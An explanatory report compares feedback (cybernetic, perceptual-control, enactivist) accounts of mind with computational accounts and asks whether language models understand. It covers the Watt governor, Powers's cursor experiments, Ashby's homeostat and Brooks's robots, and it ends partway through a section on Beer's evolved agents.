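# Feedback accounts of mind and whether AI systems understand

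## What does it mean to explain thinking by feedback, and what is the rival view?

Feedback accounts of mind are a family of theories in philosophy, cognitive science and robotics. Their supporters hold that thinking is primarily the control of what happens to an agent. The agent acts, the action changes what the agent senses, and the new sensations change the next action. On the rival computational account, thinking is the rule-governed processing of representations, which are internal states that stand for something else and can represent it correctly or incorrectly. The dispute goes back to the 1940s. It has returned with language models because some of the models' critics draw on feedback accounts. These critics argue that a program that only turns input text into output text lacks something necessary for goals, meaning and understanding, however good its output is.

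### A glass of water, explained twice

When someone picks up a glass of water and drinks from it, a computationalist explains the action as a sequence that begins at the eye. Light from the glass reaches the retina, and the brain uses it to represent where the glass is and how full it is. Rules combine this representation with the person's wish for water to form a plan, which the brain sends to the muscles as commands. The brain may rerun the whole sequence many times a second while the arm moves. But on this account, the representations and the rules that operate on them are still what explain the drinking.

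When someone lifts a glass to drink, the arm's movement changes how the glass looks and feels, which changes the pull of the muscles, which changes how the arm moves. This cycle has no fixed beginning or end, except where an observer chooses to cut it, so a feedback theorist has no obvious place to start. The theorist needs to explain why the result hardly changes although the muscle commands differ each time. The rim reaches the lips even when the glass is heavier than yesterday's and a neighbour has just knocked the drinker's elbow. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) used this example in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They wrote that a person who decides to drink selects a purpose and not a set of muscle contractions, and the contractions follow.

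The vocabulary comes from engineering. A feedback loop is a circuit in which a system's output changes its next input. Negative feedback reduces the difference between a sensed value and a reference value, which is the level at which the controller holds what it senses, such as the temperature set on a thermostat. (Positive feedback adds to the signal instead of correcting it, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker.) A disturbance is an outside influence that would move the controlled quantity if the controller did nothing, such as an open window in a heated room. *In search for an alternative to the computer metaphor of the mind* (Kelty-Stephen, Cisek and colleagues, 2022) defines a control system as one that regulates the state of its inputs by issuing suitable outputs. This reverses the usual description of a machine, because it treats the output as only a means of keeping the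 sensed input steady.

A system works in closed loop when feedback can alter an action under way, and in open loop when the action finishes without correction. In an example from Rosenblueth and colleagues, a frog's strike at a fly is probably over before a signal could travel from the retina through the brain to the muscles. Whether behavior counts as open or closed loop depends on the period considered, though. A frog that misses can look and strike again, so a series of open-loop strikes can form a closed loop.

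Computation has an equally exact source in an idealised device that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. The device has an endless tape of cells, each of which can hold a symbol from a finite alphabet. Its processor looks at one cell at a time and is always in one of finitely many states. For every pairing of symbol and state, a fixed table specifies whether the processor writes a symbol, erases one, or moves one cell left or right, and which state it takes up next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, computationalists hold that the mind literally computes, though unlike Turing's device it has a finite memory, is linked to senses and muscles, and may run many processes at once.

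The philosopher Jerry Fodor added that the symbols form a language of thought, whose parts recombine. This explains why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, since the two thoughts have the same parts in a different order. Carrying a glass has no obvious counterpart to this recombination, so a feedback theorist who wants to explain all of thinking still has to account for it.

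Fodor also held that there is "no computation without representation", a slogan that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Theory of Mind* links to the classical version of the view. Other computationalists disagree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* mentions computational accounts that do without the representational theory of mind, so an argument against representations is not by itself an argument against computation.

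Pattern matching means producing outputs from regularities found in past data. For example, builders could record thousands of people lifting glasses and have a robot arm make whatever movement usually followed a view like its current one. Many writers use the term as a criticism. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) contrasts pattern matching with flexible reasoning and cites, among other evidence, the finding that language models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) uses the term to describe people too. It argues that everyday causal problems are open-ended and full of particulars, so matching on those particulars often serves people better than an abstract model would. If that is right, calling a system a pattern matcher does not by itself show that it fails to understand, and this report uses the term neutrally.

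A world model is an internal structure that a system can use to predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. The idea of feedback is compatible with having one. Rosenblueth and colleagues already distinguished an amoeba, which only follows a source, from a cat, which runs toward where the mouse is going to be, and they classed the behavior of both as feedback.

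### From gun control to active inference

The feedback account grew out of work on anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, as Pickering notes in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback. Engineers had used negative feedback in steam-engine governors since the nineteenth century. In 1943 Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth took the new step of applying one analysis to machines, animals and people. The analysis could cover all three because the energy involved did not matter. "It was information that went around the circuit," in the words of *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several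 Extensions*, an early cybernetic recollection.

Wiener named the field cybernetics in 1947, from the Greek for "steersman". Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* traces its central ideas to a 1940 paper by the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby and describes the machines that followed. The best known was the "tortoise", a small wheeled robot that the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built in 1948–49. It wandered until its batteries ran low, then headed for a light over its hutch and recharged there.

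The computational account also dates from 1943 and shares some of its founders with the feedback account. That year, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a logical model of nervous activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits them with first suggesting that something like a Turing machine might be a good model for the mind, while Asaro counts their paper as one of the two that began cybernetics. The two accounts separated in the 1950s, partly on purpose. In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, John McCarthy recalled that he invented the name "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics, whose "concentration on analog feedback seemed misguided". He also wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him. McCarthy and his colleagues wrote programs that manipulated symbols, an approach that later writers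 call symbolic AI.

In his *"Getting Started" Guide to Cybernetics*, Pangaro writes that AI researchers treat knowledge as something a machine can store, whereas for a cybernetician a system needs only enough contact with the world to correct its actions toward a goal. Pangaro is a partisan of cybernetics, and his contrast fits present systems less well because he had the rule-based programs of the 1980s in mind. According to a passage quoted in *On AI vs/as cybernetics*, statistics and pattern recognition belonged to Wiener's programme while McCarthy relied on logic, and Wiener's agenda now dominates under McCarthy's label, "artificial intelligence". Language models do owe more to statistics than to logic. Whether they also have anything like Wiener's closed loop depends on the stage of their training or use.

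Cybernetics dissolved as a field during the 1970s, but researchers in several areas revived its central idea. They disagree above all about representations. The cyberneticians of 1943 had left that question open, because their method considered a system's inputs and outputs and set aside its internal organisation. In the 1980s and 1990s, Rodney Brooks and other roboticists built machines from many small routines that each linked sensing to acting, with no central representation of their surroundings. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. Supporters of dynamical systems theory describe an agent and its surroundings by coupled differential equations, in which the rate of change of each depends on the state of the other, and many of them present this as a replacement for computation. Some researchers who use such equations disagree. Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog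 Computation*, calls the rejection of computation too hasty and proposes analog computers as a model for embodied minds. *Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, a researcher's notebook, describes the supposed opposition between dynamics and computation as "deeply misguided".

Enactivism is the view that cognition consists in an agent's skilled, self-maintaining engagement with its surroundings. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the term in 1991. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three varieties. Original enactivists ground cognition in how living things maintain themselves. Sensorimotor enactivists hold that perceiving is a practical mastery of how sensations change with movement. Radical enactivists reject representation most strongly, denying that basic forms of cognition have any content. Rafiee and Sutton (2026) bring these ideas to AI in *Toward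 Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, and also reject the view that perception builds an internal representation of the world.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed active inference, a theory that retains the idea of an internal model and explains the model by its role in control. On this theory, perception and action both serve to reduce the mismatch between predicted and actual sensations. When someone goes to drink, their brain predicts the feel of water on their lips, and their arm moves until the prediction comes true. *Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition* discusses the prospects for combining such theories with enactivism. Combining them is not simple, because an internal model looks much like what radical enactivists deny.

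So "feedback account" can mean either that control makes representations unnecessary or that representations exist to serve control. Evidence of a world model inside a system would count against radical enactivism but not against active inference.

### Training and running a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of existing text and adjust the weights so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity they reduce is the average, over all positions *t* in the text, of

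−log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

where *x*ₜ is the token that stands at position *t*. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the right token a probability of 0.2 incurs a loss of about 1.6 at that position; at a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.1. The training procedure moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and then repeats this on more text.

When a model's prediction is wrong, training corrects its weights, so in that sense the training procedure and the weights form a feedback loop. But the text that follows is the same whether the prediction was good or bad. This training is passive, meaning that the model learns from data others have selected rather than from the results of its own actions. A model trained this way can learn to write excellent instructions for carrying a glass of water without ever receiving feedback about what happens to the water.

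In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, something scores it, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a second model that imitates people's preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Unlike in pretraining, what the model learns from depends on its own outputs. Rafiee and Sutton describe language models as learning by imitating patterns in human-generated data. That describes pretraining fairly well but is incomplete for a model that has also gone through reinforcement learning. *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, counts reinforcement learning as part of what makes up a system like ChatGPT.

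In ordinary use the weights stay fixed. The model computes probabilities for the next token, software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once, and text outside it doesn't affect the output unless software puts it back. A user who corrects a model in conversation changes the context but not the weights, so the correction is gone in a new conversation unless the software saved it.

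Even this is a feedback loop by the bare definition, since each token the model emits becomes part of its next input, but the text fed back is the model's own. In a tool loop, the model also receives input from outside. It issues an action, such as a search or a command to run a program, software carries it out, and the result returns as new input.

### What "does it understand?" asks

At least three questions hide in this one, and a system can get a different answer on each.

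Does the system have goals, meaning that it acts to bring something about, by a standard that is more than an observer's way of talking? The thermostat is the usual example of a system for which this is hard to decide. Do the system's states have semantic content, meaning that they are about something and can be true or false? A printed tide table has such content, since it can be wrong about Tuesday's high water, but it has no goals. Does the system grasp how things depend on one another well enough to work out what would change if something else did?

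Chen and colleagues illustrate the question about dependence with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements. EQUATION calculates the distance as ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. Someone who equates understanding with the test score will prefer LOOK-UP. But for a time missing from the table, only EQUATION can give an answer. The philosopher James Woodward ties understanding to this ability to answer "what if things had been different?" questions. EQUATION has some of this ability but no goal, and its *t* may not refer to time until somebody uses it that way.

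That doubt is about content, and specifically about grounding, which is whatever connects a system's internal states or words to the things they are about. Chen and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". On one view, the label is about strawberries because the training pictures showed strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. Some philosophers extend this view to language models, because their training text comes from people who interacted with the world. Others think grounding requires sensing and moving, or an intention to communicate.

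Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness, and some hold that consciously imagining something adds to understanding it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and then sees a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. One can still ask about goals, content and dependence without deciding whether a system feels anything, and answering yes to all three questions would not show that it does.

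It also matters which system the question is about. Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds: a trained system, whose weights are "frozen"; an embedded system, which can also use tools or other resources while it runs; and a distributed system, in which the understanding may belong only to a model and a person together. A critic who shows that fixed weights alone never check a guess against the world would need another argument for the same weights inside a program that runs code and returns the error messages.

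## How does a feedback loop control what it senses?

The arithmetic of negative feedback is short, and it shows how a loop can cancel a disturbance that it has no means of sensing.

Take a person who uses a hand-held stick to keep a cursor on the centre line of a screen, while a computer program pushes the cursor up or down. Let *p* be the sensed position of the cursor in millimetres above the line, and *r* the reference value, which is 0 if the person wants the cursor on the line. The stick contributes a movement *o*, the output, and the program contributes a movement *d*, the disturbance. The screen shows only their sum:

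*p* = *o* + *d*

The person moves the stick against the error, *r* − *p*. In the simplest case the output is proportional to the error:

*o* = *G*(*r* − *p*)

*G* is the gain, the amount of output per unit of error. The output depends on the sensed position and the sensed position depends on the output, so both equations have to hold together. Putting the second into the first and solving for *p* gives

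*p* = (*Gr* + *d*)/(1 + *G*)

Suppose the program pushes the cursor up by 10 mm and *G* is 9. The cursor would sit 10 mm above the line if nobody moved the stick. With the loop closed, *p* is 10/10 = 1 and *o* is 9 × (0 − 1) = −9. Moving the stick cancels 9 of the 10 mm, although the person sees only the remaining 1 mm. If the person now decides to hold the cursor 20 mm above the line, *r* becomes 20 and the cursor settles at 19.

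A higher gain leaves a smaller error. It also makes the loop less sensitive to wear in its parts. If wear halves the gain from 98 to 49, the error grows only from 0.1 mm to 0.2 mm. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of control devices, describes how the engineer Harold Black used this in 1927. He was designing amplifiers for undersea telephone cables, and their vacuum tubes would weaken for twenty years with nobody to service them. Black gave the amplifiers far more amplification than they needed and used negative feedback to cut it sharply, so the ageing of the tubes hardly affected the signal.

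### Integral action, delay and oscillation

A proportional loop with a steady disturbance always leaves some error, because without error it would produce no output. Integral action removes the leftover by letting the output build up for as long as any error lasts:

d*o*/d*t* = *K*(*r* − *p*)

Here *K* sets how fast the output builds up. The output stops changing only when *p* equals *r*, so in the cursor example it reaches −10 and stays there. The accumulated effect of past errors now holds the cursor in place.

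These results describe where a loop settles, but a delay can keep it from settling. Suppose the person with a gain of 9 responds in steps, each time to the cursor's position one step earlier. The cursor starts at 10, so the stick moves it by −90 and it lands at −80. The next output is +720. William Powers, an engineer who spent decades applying control theory to psychology, worked through this problem in a 1978 paper. He showed in *Living Control Systems* that a loop that runs in such steps settles only if its gain is below 1, which is too weak to control much.

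His remedy was to let the output move only a fraction of the way towards its newly computed value at each step. With a gain of 9 and a fraction of 0.1, the output reaches −9 in one step and stays there. At 0.2 it swings between 0 and −18 for ever, and above 0.2 the swings grow. The best fraction is 1/(1 + *G*) and the limit is twice that, so a loop with high gain has to change its output slowly. Integral action is limited in the same way. If the sensed value is τ seconds old, the loop settles only while *K* × τ stays below π/2, or about 1.57. A person adjusting a shower has exceeded this limit when the water keeps swinging between freezing and scalding.

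### Organisms as controllers of perception

Powers built perceptual control theory, or PCT, on this mechanism. Its central claim is that organisms control their perceptions by varying their movements as needed. He thought psychologists had missed this partly because of a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics*. It shows the reference value as an arrow marked "input" entering the loop from outside, and readers took it for a stimulus. A user sets the reference value of an engineered device, but Powers argued that processes inside an animal set the animal's reference values. Whether having such a value amounts to having a purpose is a separate question.

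If PCT is right, it is a mistake to infer how an organism works from how its behaviour varies with a supposed stimulus. When the gain, which describes how strongly the organism responds, is high, the equations above reduce to *o* ≈ *r* − *d*, which no longer contains the gain. Powers illustrated this with a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head and which turns its head to follow a bug. An observer who plots head angle against the bug's position gets a regular line. The line comes from the geometry of looking at the bug, but the observer may credit it to the bird's nervous system. When the bird follows well, the bug's image barely moves on the bird's retina, so the supposed stimulus hardly changes.

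Powers tested this with the cursor task. The computer distorted the link between stick and cursor, so that equal movements of the stick had unequal effects on the screen. People still kept the cursor steady, and most didn't notice the distortion. Plotted against the disturbance, their stick movements traced the inverse of the distortion Powers had programmed. A researcher could mistake that curve for a law of human responses, when its shape came from the software.

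Powers proposed the test for the controlled variable to find out what an organism controls. The researcher guesses which variable a person is controlling, disturbs it, and calculates how much it would vary if nobody were controlling it. If it varies much less than that because the person's actions oppose the disturbance, the researcher keeps the guess. The researcher then blocks the person's view of the variable, which should make control fail.

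In one experiment four cursors moved up and down side by side, each under its own random disturbance. A single stick moved all four, two of them in the opposite direction to the others. Powers asked people to choose one cursor and hold it still. To identify it from the data he compared the variance he expected without control, *V*ₑₓₚ, with the variance he observed, *V*ₒᵦₛ:

*S* = 1 − √(*V*ₑₓₚ/*V*ₒᵦₛ)

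A value near 0 means no control. In his simpler one-cursor tasks, the controlled cursor typically scored between −4 and −9, so its movements had a fifth to a tenth of the expected spread. Covering the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard ended control, but covering the others made no difference. People could also control less obvious things, such as the gap between two cursors or the straightness of a line through three. They could control only one thing at a time because the stick moved in only one dimension.

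The stick's position normally correlated above 0.99 with the disturbance, which nobody could see, and below 0.1 with the controlled cursor, which the person was watching. A psychologist using correlation to find the stimulus would have wrongly ruled out the cursor. No fixed response to the cursor's position could produce that pattern, so this is good evidence that people in the task work as closed loops, although Powers reported typical runs by practised people and no group statistics.

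A later study supplies the statistics. Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, had 20 adults follow a randomly moving target with a joystick in one-minute runs. They fitted a loop to 15 runs from each person, then used it to predict 15 further runs that day and 15 more at least a week later. At each time step Δ*t* the model updated its output by this rule:

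*o*(new) = *o*(old) + [*K*ₒ × *e* − *K*_d × *o*(old)] × Δ*t*

Here *e* is the error one delay earlier. The rule is leaky integral control, and at steady state it behaves like a proportional loop with gain *K*ₒ/*K*_d. The model has four parameters for each person: the two constants, the delay and the reference value.

Each person's own model missed their cursor movements by 2.05% of the target's range on the first day and 1.82% at follow-up. Models fitted to other people missed by 2.11% and 1.91%, so the advantage of a person's own model was statistically significant but tiny. Parker and colleagues had set each person's target speed so that the person tracked it with less than 3% error. A model that simply put the cursor on the target would therefore have missed people's movements by about 3% at most. The close fit shows that a simple loop is enough to reproduce skilled tracking, but it is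 weaker evidence that people use this loop and not some other accurate method.

### Loops that set the goals of other loops

One loop can hold one quantity steady, but a person drinking tea controls many at once. PCT arranges loops in a hierarchy in which the output of a higher loop becomes the reference value of a lower one. According to Henry Yin, a neuroscientist who advocates the theory, the higher loop can't command the muscles directly because the lower loop would cancel the commanded movement as it would any other disturbance. The higher loop has to change the value at which the lower one keeps its quantity.

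Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, gives the example of a hot cup. A low-level loop withdraws the hand when heat on the skin passes a limit. A higher loop that prevents dropping the cup can raise that limit, and a still higher loop may prevent embarrassment. Yin places what Ashby called essential variables at the top. These are variables, such as body temperature and blood sugar, that an animal has to keep within bounds to stay alive.

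The hierarchy also lets PCT explain anticipation, which is hard to explain with a single loop because the loop can't respond until a disturbance has begun to change the sensed value. When a tone regularly comes before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink at the tone. Yin proposes that a higher loop detects the tone and changes the blink circuit's reference value, so the eye closes early. As evidence, he cites experiments in which blocking the red nucleus, a brain structure, abolished the learned blink but left the ordinary one intact. These results are consistent with a separate pathway acting on the blink circuit, but they don't show that the pathway's signal is a reference value.

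### Ashby's homeostat and the law of requisite variety

A loop with its connections reversed is worse than no loop, because each correction increases the error. This would happen if the stick pushed the cursor in the direction of the error. Similarly, Yin points out that a body in a room where sweating raised the temperature would keep sweating. The connections therefore have to be set correctly, and Ashby built a machine in 1948 to show that blind trial and error could do this.

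Ashby's homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet that could swing to either side of a central position. Every unit sent an electric current to the other three and back to itself, and these currents turned the magnets. Depending on the settings of the connections, the magnets either came to rest near the centre after a push or swung to the end of their range. When a magnet moved beyond its limits, a switch in that unit stepped to another of 25 settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switches kept stepping until the four units reached a stable combination. If Ashby reversed a connection by hand, the machine would settle again after some more stepping.

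The homeostat has a fast feedback loop that moves the magnets and a slow one that rewires the fast one when it fails. Powers adopted a similar idea for learning, which he called reorganisation. Persistent error in an essential variable causes random changes to other loops until the error falls. This method is slow when many parts must succeed at once. If each of four units had an even chance of finding a good setting and all had to succeed together, the machine would need about 16 tries. A hundred such units would need about 10³⁰. Random search can build something as large as a nervous system only if it can work on one part at a time and keep what already works.

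Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what a regulator can achieve, however it gets its connections. For example, a dial might have six positions in a circle, numbered 0 to 5. A disturbance turns it forward from 0 by zero to five steps, and the regulator has to return it to 0 but can turn it back by at most two steps.

| Disturbance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn back by | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
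| Final position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Two final positions remain, and no choice of responses would leave only one, because each response can bring just one disturbance to any given position. With six responses, the regulator could always reach 0. In general, if different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any one response, the number of outcomes can't fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

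The law covers how many responses a regulator needs, but not how it finds the right one. Its choice has to depend on the disturbance, and in the cursor example it does so through the millimetre of error that remains. A pure feedback loop can't cancel a changing disturbance perfectly, because if no error ever appeared, nothing would change the output. A regulator that could forecast the disturbance would escape this limit. Ashby's later work with Roger Conant, the good regulator theorem, concerns whether good regulators must contain models.

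### Why most psychologists have not adopted the theory

Negative feedback is uncontroversial. Physiologists use it to explain homeostasis, the maintenance of stable conditions inside the body, and *PCT and Beyond* (2016) calls it endemic in robotics. The claim that all behaviour is the control of perception is less widely accepted. The theory's own association, IAPCT, acknowledges that many academics reject it and complains that many psychologists who say they use it misread it. Mary Powers (1994) made a similar complaint about self-regulation research that followed Charles Carver and Michael Scheier, the psychologists who brought a version of the model into mainstream psychology. In 2015, Mansell and Carey, in *A perceptual control revolution?*, were still introducing the theory to readers of the British Psychological Society's magazine.

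Powers thought his colleagues resisted PCT because accepting it would have meant giving up so much. Behaviourists held that food strengthens, or reinforces, whatever action produced it. PCT treats the rate at which a rat gets food as a variable the rat controls. If the rat suddenly has to press a lever twice as many times for each pellet, it should press twice as fast, and if someone drops free pellets into the dish, it should slow down. Powers said that published findings agreed with both predictions, though he acknowledged that the effort would interfere when the demands became extreme. If this explanation is accepted, psychologists no longer need reinforcement to explain how fast the rat presses. Powers went further and denied that reinforcement exists.

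Vancouver's *Response to Bandura* recounts two attacks by Albert Bandura, a leading twentieth-century psychologist, one written with Edwin Locke in 2003 and the other alone in 2012. Their best-known objection is that people do more than reduce discrepancies. For example, a runner who has just met her target sets a faster one, which creates an error where there was none. Defenders of PCT can reply that a higher loop raised the lower loop's reference value. That reply is coherent, but it carries little weight unless someone can identify the perception the higher loop controls and then disturb it to test the claim.

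People lag behind a target that moves unpredictably but keep up with one that repeats its path, which many movement researchers take as a sign that the brain predicts the path. Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020), in *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, propose a simpler explanation: people see a moving target shifted by an amount that depends on its velocity, so an ordinary feedback loop can keep up. Still, correcting position for velocity is itself a simple form of prediction. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) quotes a comparison in which active inference includes anticipation in action and PCT does not. It also mentions older experiments in which pilots changed how they controlled an aircraft when its properties changed, which a loop with fixed constants would not do.

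The evidence for PCT is also narrow. By 2020, only about a dozen published studies, with 53 participants in total, had simulated human tracking with a PCT model. *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* adds models of how fielders catch a fly ball and how nurses' work schedules are selected, but most of the quantitative tests involve hand movements and a screen.

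### From blood pressure to proofs

Feedback works best as an explanation where researchers can measure the controlled quantity and the direction of a useful correction is stable. In the control of blood pressure, for example, sensors in the neck respond to the pressure, cells in the brainstem compare the sensors' signal with a built-in rate, and the heart speeds up or slows down. Posture is similar, since muscles that hold a limb in place have to adjust to unexpected loads. To explain reaching and walking, Yin draws on the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein, who observed that a trained runner's steps look identical although the forces on the legs always differ. Bernstein wrote that ten identical sets of nerve impulses would produce at best ten ugly steps, each different from the others. Sensory correction makes the steps alike. This argument is strong for movements slow enough to correct while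 they are under way, but faster ones may also depend on prediction.

Richard Marken, in his foreword to Powers's papers, makes the much broader claim that control theory can model everything "from tensing muscles to writing poems". Nobody has shown this for planning, conversation or mathematics. In the cursor task, the error is a number whose sign gives the direction to push. A mathematician can also be described as comparing a draft proof with a standard and revising it until they match, but an error such as "this step does not follow" doesn't indicate how to fix the proof. The mathematician has to work out that the step fails, then find a change that repairs it among countless possible ones. A feedback diagram assigns the first job to the box that produces *p* and the second to the box that produces *o*, but nobody has specified how either box would work for proofs.

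## Can a system control well without computing or representing?

The boxes in a feedback diagram could contain anything, including a program that manipulates symbols. Some theorists go further and claim that good control often involves no computation or representation, and that much of thinking may be control of this sort. Their most famous example is the centrifugal governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine.

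### The Watt governor

The engine in a spinning mill has to run at an even speed, although the boiler pressure and workload vary. Someone could adjust the steam by hand at the throttle valve. The philosopher Tim van Gelder, in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), compared two devices that could replace that person. One is imaginary and works by computation. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, lists its steps from an earlier version of van Gelder's argument. The device measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change and then how far to turn the valve, turns it, and starts again. Its parts pass one another numbers that stand for speeds and pressures.

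The other device is the centrifugal governor, usually credited to James Watt. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end, and the balls swing outwards and up as the spindle turns faster. A linkage connects the arms to the valve, so that rising arms close it and falling arms open it. The arms obey this equation of motion:

d²*θ*/d*t*² = (*nω*)² cos *θ* sin *θ* − (*g*/*l*) sin *θ* − *c* d*θ*/d*t*

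Here *θ* is the angle of the arms from the vertical, *ω* the engine's speed, *n* the gearing between engine and spindle, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *l* the length of the arms and *c* the friction in the hinges. The left side is the arms' acceleration. On the right, the first term is the outward push from the spinning, which grows with the square of the speed. The other terms are gravity, which pulls the arms back down, and friction, which opposes their movement.

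At a constant speed the arms settle where the push and gravity cancel, at cos *θ* = *g*/(*l*(*nω*)²). Arms 30 cm long settle at 48° when the spindle turns 67 times a minute and at 59° when it turns 76 times. The governor is a proportional controller, so it leaves some error in the speed. A heavier load needs a wider valve opening, which requires lower arms, and the arms stay lower only if the engine runs a little slower.

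In the equation for the arms, *θ* is the variable and *ω* is a parameter, a quantity that affects the arms from outside. In the engine's equation, *ω* is the variable and the valve setting, which depends on *θ*, is the parameter. Van Gelder calls this relation coupling. He concluded that it explains the governor completely and that the governor contains no representations.

The obvious objection is that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. Van Gelder gave two replies, which Wheeler endorses. First, the angle affects the engine's speed as well as being affected by it, so it does not simply register the speed. Second, the angle corresponds to the speed only while the engine runs steadily, but the governor matters most when the speed is changing.

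Neither reply is decisive. An autopilot's altitude reading also affects the altitude, through the controls, but it still represents the altitude. And a representation has to be capable of error, so when the angle lags behind a changing speed, it may just be briefly wrong. William Bechtel argued in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the angle represents the speed because it stands in for the speed and the valve uses it that way.

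Suppose rust holds the governor's arms down while the engine races. An engineer could explain the failure by saying that the arms indicated too low a speed. The equation of motion, with a much larger friction term, predicts the same failure without treating the arms as indicating anything. Bechtel's description is therefore legitimate, but it adds no prediction. It also gives computationalists very little support, because an arm angle that controls one valve, and only while the engine is there to move the arms, is nothing like a sentence in Fodor's language of thought.

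### Brooks's robots and what they could leave out

A governor has only one quantity to hold steady, whereas Brooks's robots had to find their way around offices. The earlier robot Shakey had shown how hard this was with a central model. One of its modules built a symbolic description of the room, others used the description to plan, and its motors carried out the plan. Wheeler (1994), in *For Whom the Bell Tolls?*, points out that Shakey's surroundings helped it a great deal. Its rooms held a few static blocks, whose faces the designers had painted different colours so that the camera could find the edges. In a busy corridor, such a robot has to keep working out which of its stored facts each event has changed. This is a version of the frame problem, and Wheeler argues that it becomes unmanageable at the speed at which an animal or robot has to act.

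Brooks and his colleagues arranged their robots' routines in layers, each for one kind of behaviour, such as avoiding objects or exploring. They got each layer working on a real robot before adding the next. All the layers ran at once and affected one another only by blocking or overriding signals. Herbert, a robot with fourteen layers, moved around the crowded halls of MIT, collecting empty drink cans and dropping them in a bin.

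*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes how Herbert's parts coordinated. The routine that looked for cans drove the robot until its arm was in front of one, but it sent the arm no message. The arm's routines monitored the wheels and began to reach when the wheels stopped. The stationary wheels replaced the stored fact, such as "there is a can ahead", that a designer of Shakey's generation would have had the arm consult.

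Wheeler accepts that some of these robots used representations. He describes one, built by Franceschini and colleagues, with a layer that continually maps nearby obstacles relative to the robot's current heading. The robot uses the map at once and never stores it. Brooks's methods therefore allow some representation, but the design excludes a general-purpose description of the world for every part of the robot to consult.

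Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio asked how far the approach extends. In *Doing Without Representing?* (1994), they called some problems "representation-hungry". These include problems about things that are absent, do not exist or might have happened, and about things that belong together for an abstract reason but share no simple mark a sensor could detect. Herbert could collect the cans it came across, but it could not have prepared for the cans that Friday's party would leave behind, or picked out only those with a refundable deposit. Its designers gave it a job in which its sensors could detect everything relevant when it was needed, so its success doesn't show whether the approach would work for representation-hungry problems.

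A defender of Brooks can answer that people often deal with absent things by using something present, such as a shopping list. They do, and this reduces the number of problems that require internal representation. But a shopping list is itself a representation, and whoever wrote "milk" on it had to think of milk when none was in view.

### Beer's agents

Randall Beer, a researcher in artificial life, studied a task that involves a little abstraction, telling one shape from another. In the version he analysed in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), a simulated agent moves left and right along the bottom of an arena while objects fall towards it. It has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It senses each object only through seven rays, each measuring the distance to whatever it hits.

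The agent's network has fourteen model neurons: seven receive input from the rays, two drive the agent left and right, and five connect these groups. The activity *yᵢ* of each neuron follows an equation of this form:

*τᵢ* d*yᵢ*/d*t* = −*yᵢ* + Σ *wⱼᵢ* σ(*yⱼ* + *bⱼ*) + *Iᵢ*

The activity decays at a rate set by *τᵢ*. Other neurons raise or lower it through connections of strength *wⱼᵢ*. The term *bⱼ* is a fixed bias, and σ squeezes a neuron's activity into the range from 0 to 1. *Iᵢ* is the input from a ray, if the neuron has one. Beer used an evolutionary algorithm to find the connection strengths. Over many generations, it tried many networks, kept those that scored well and varied them.

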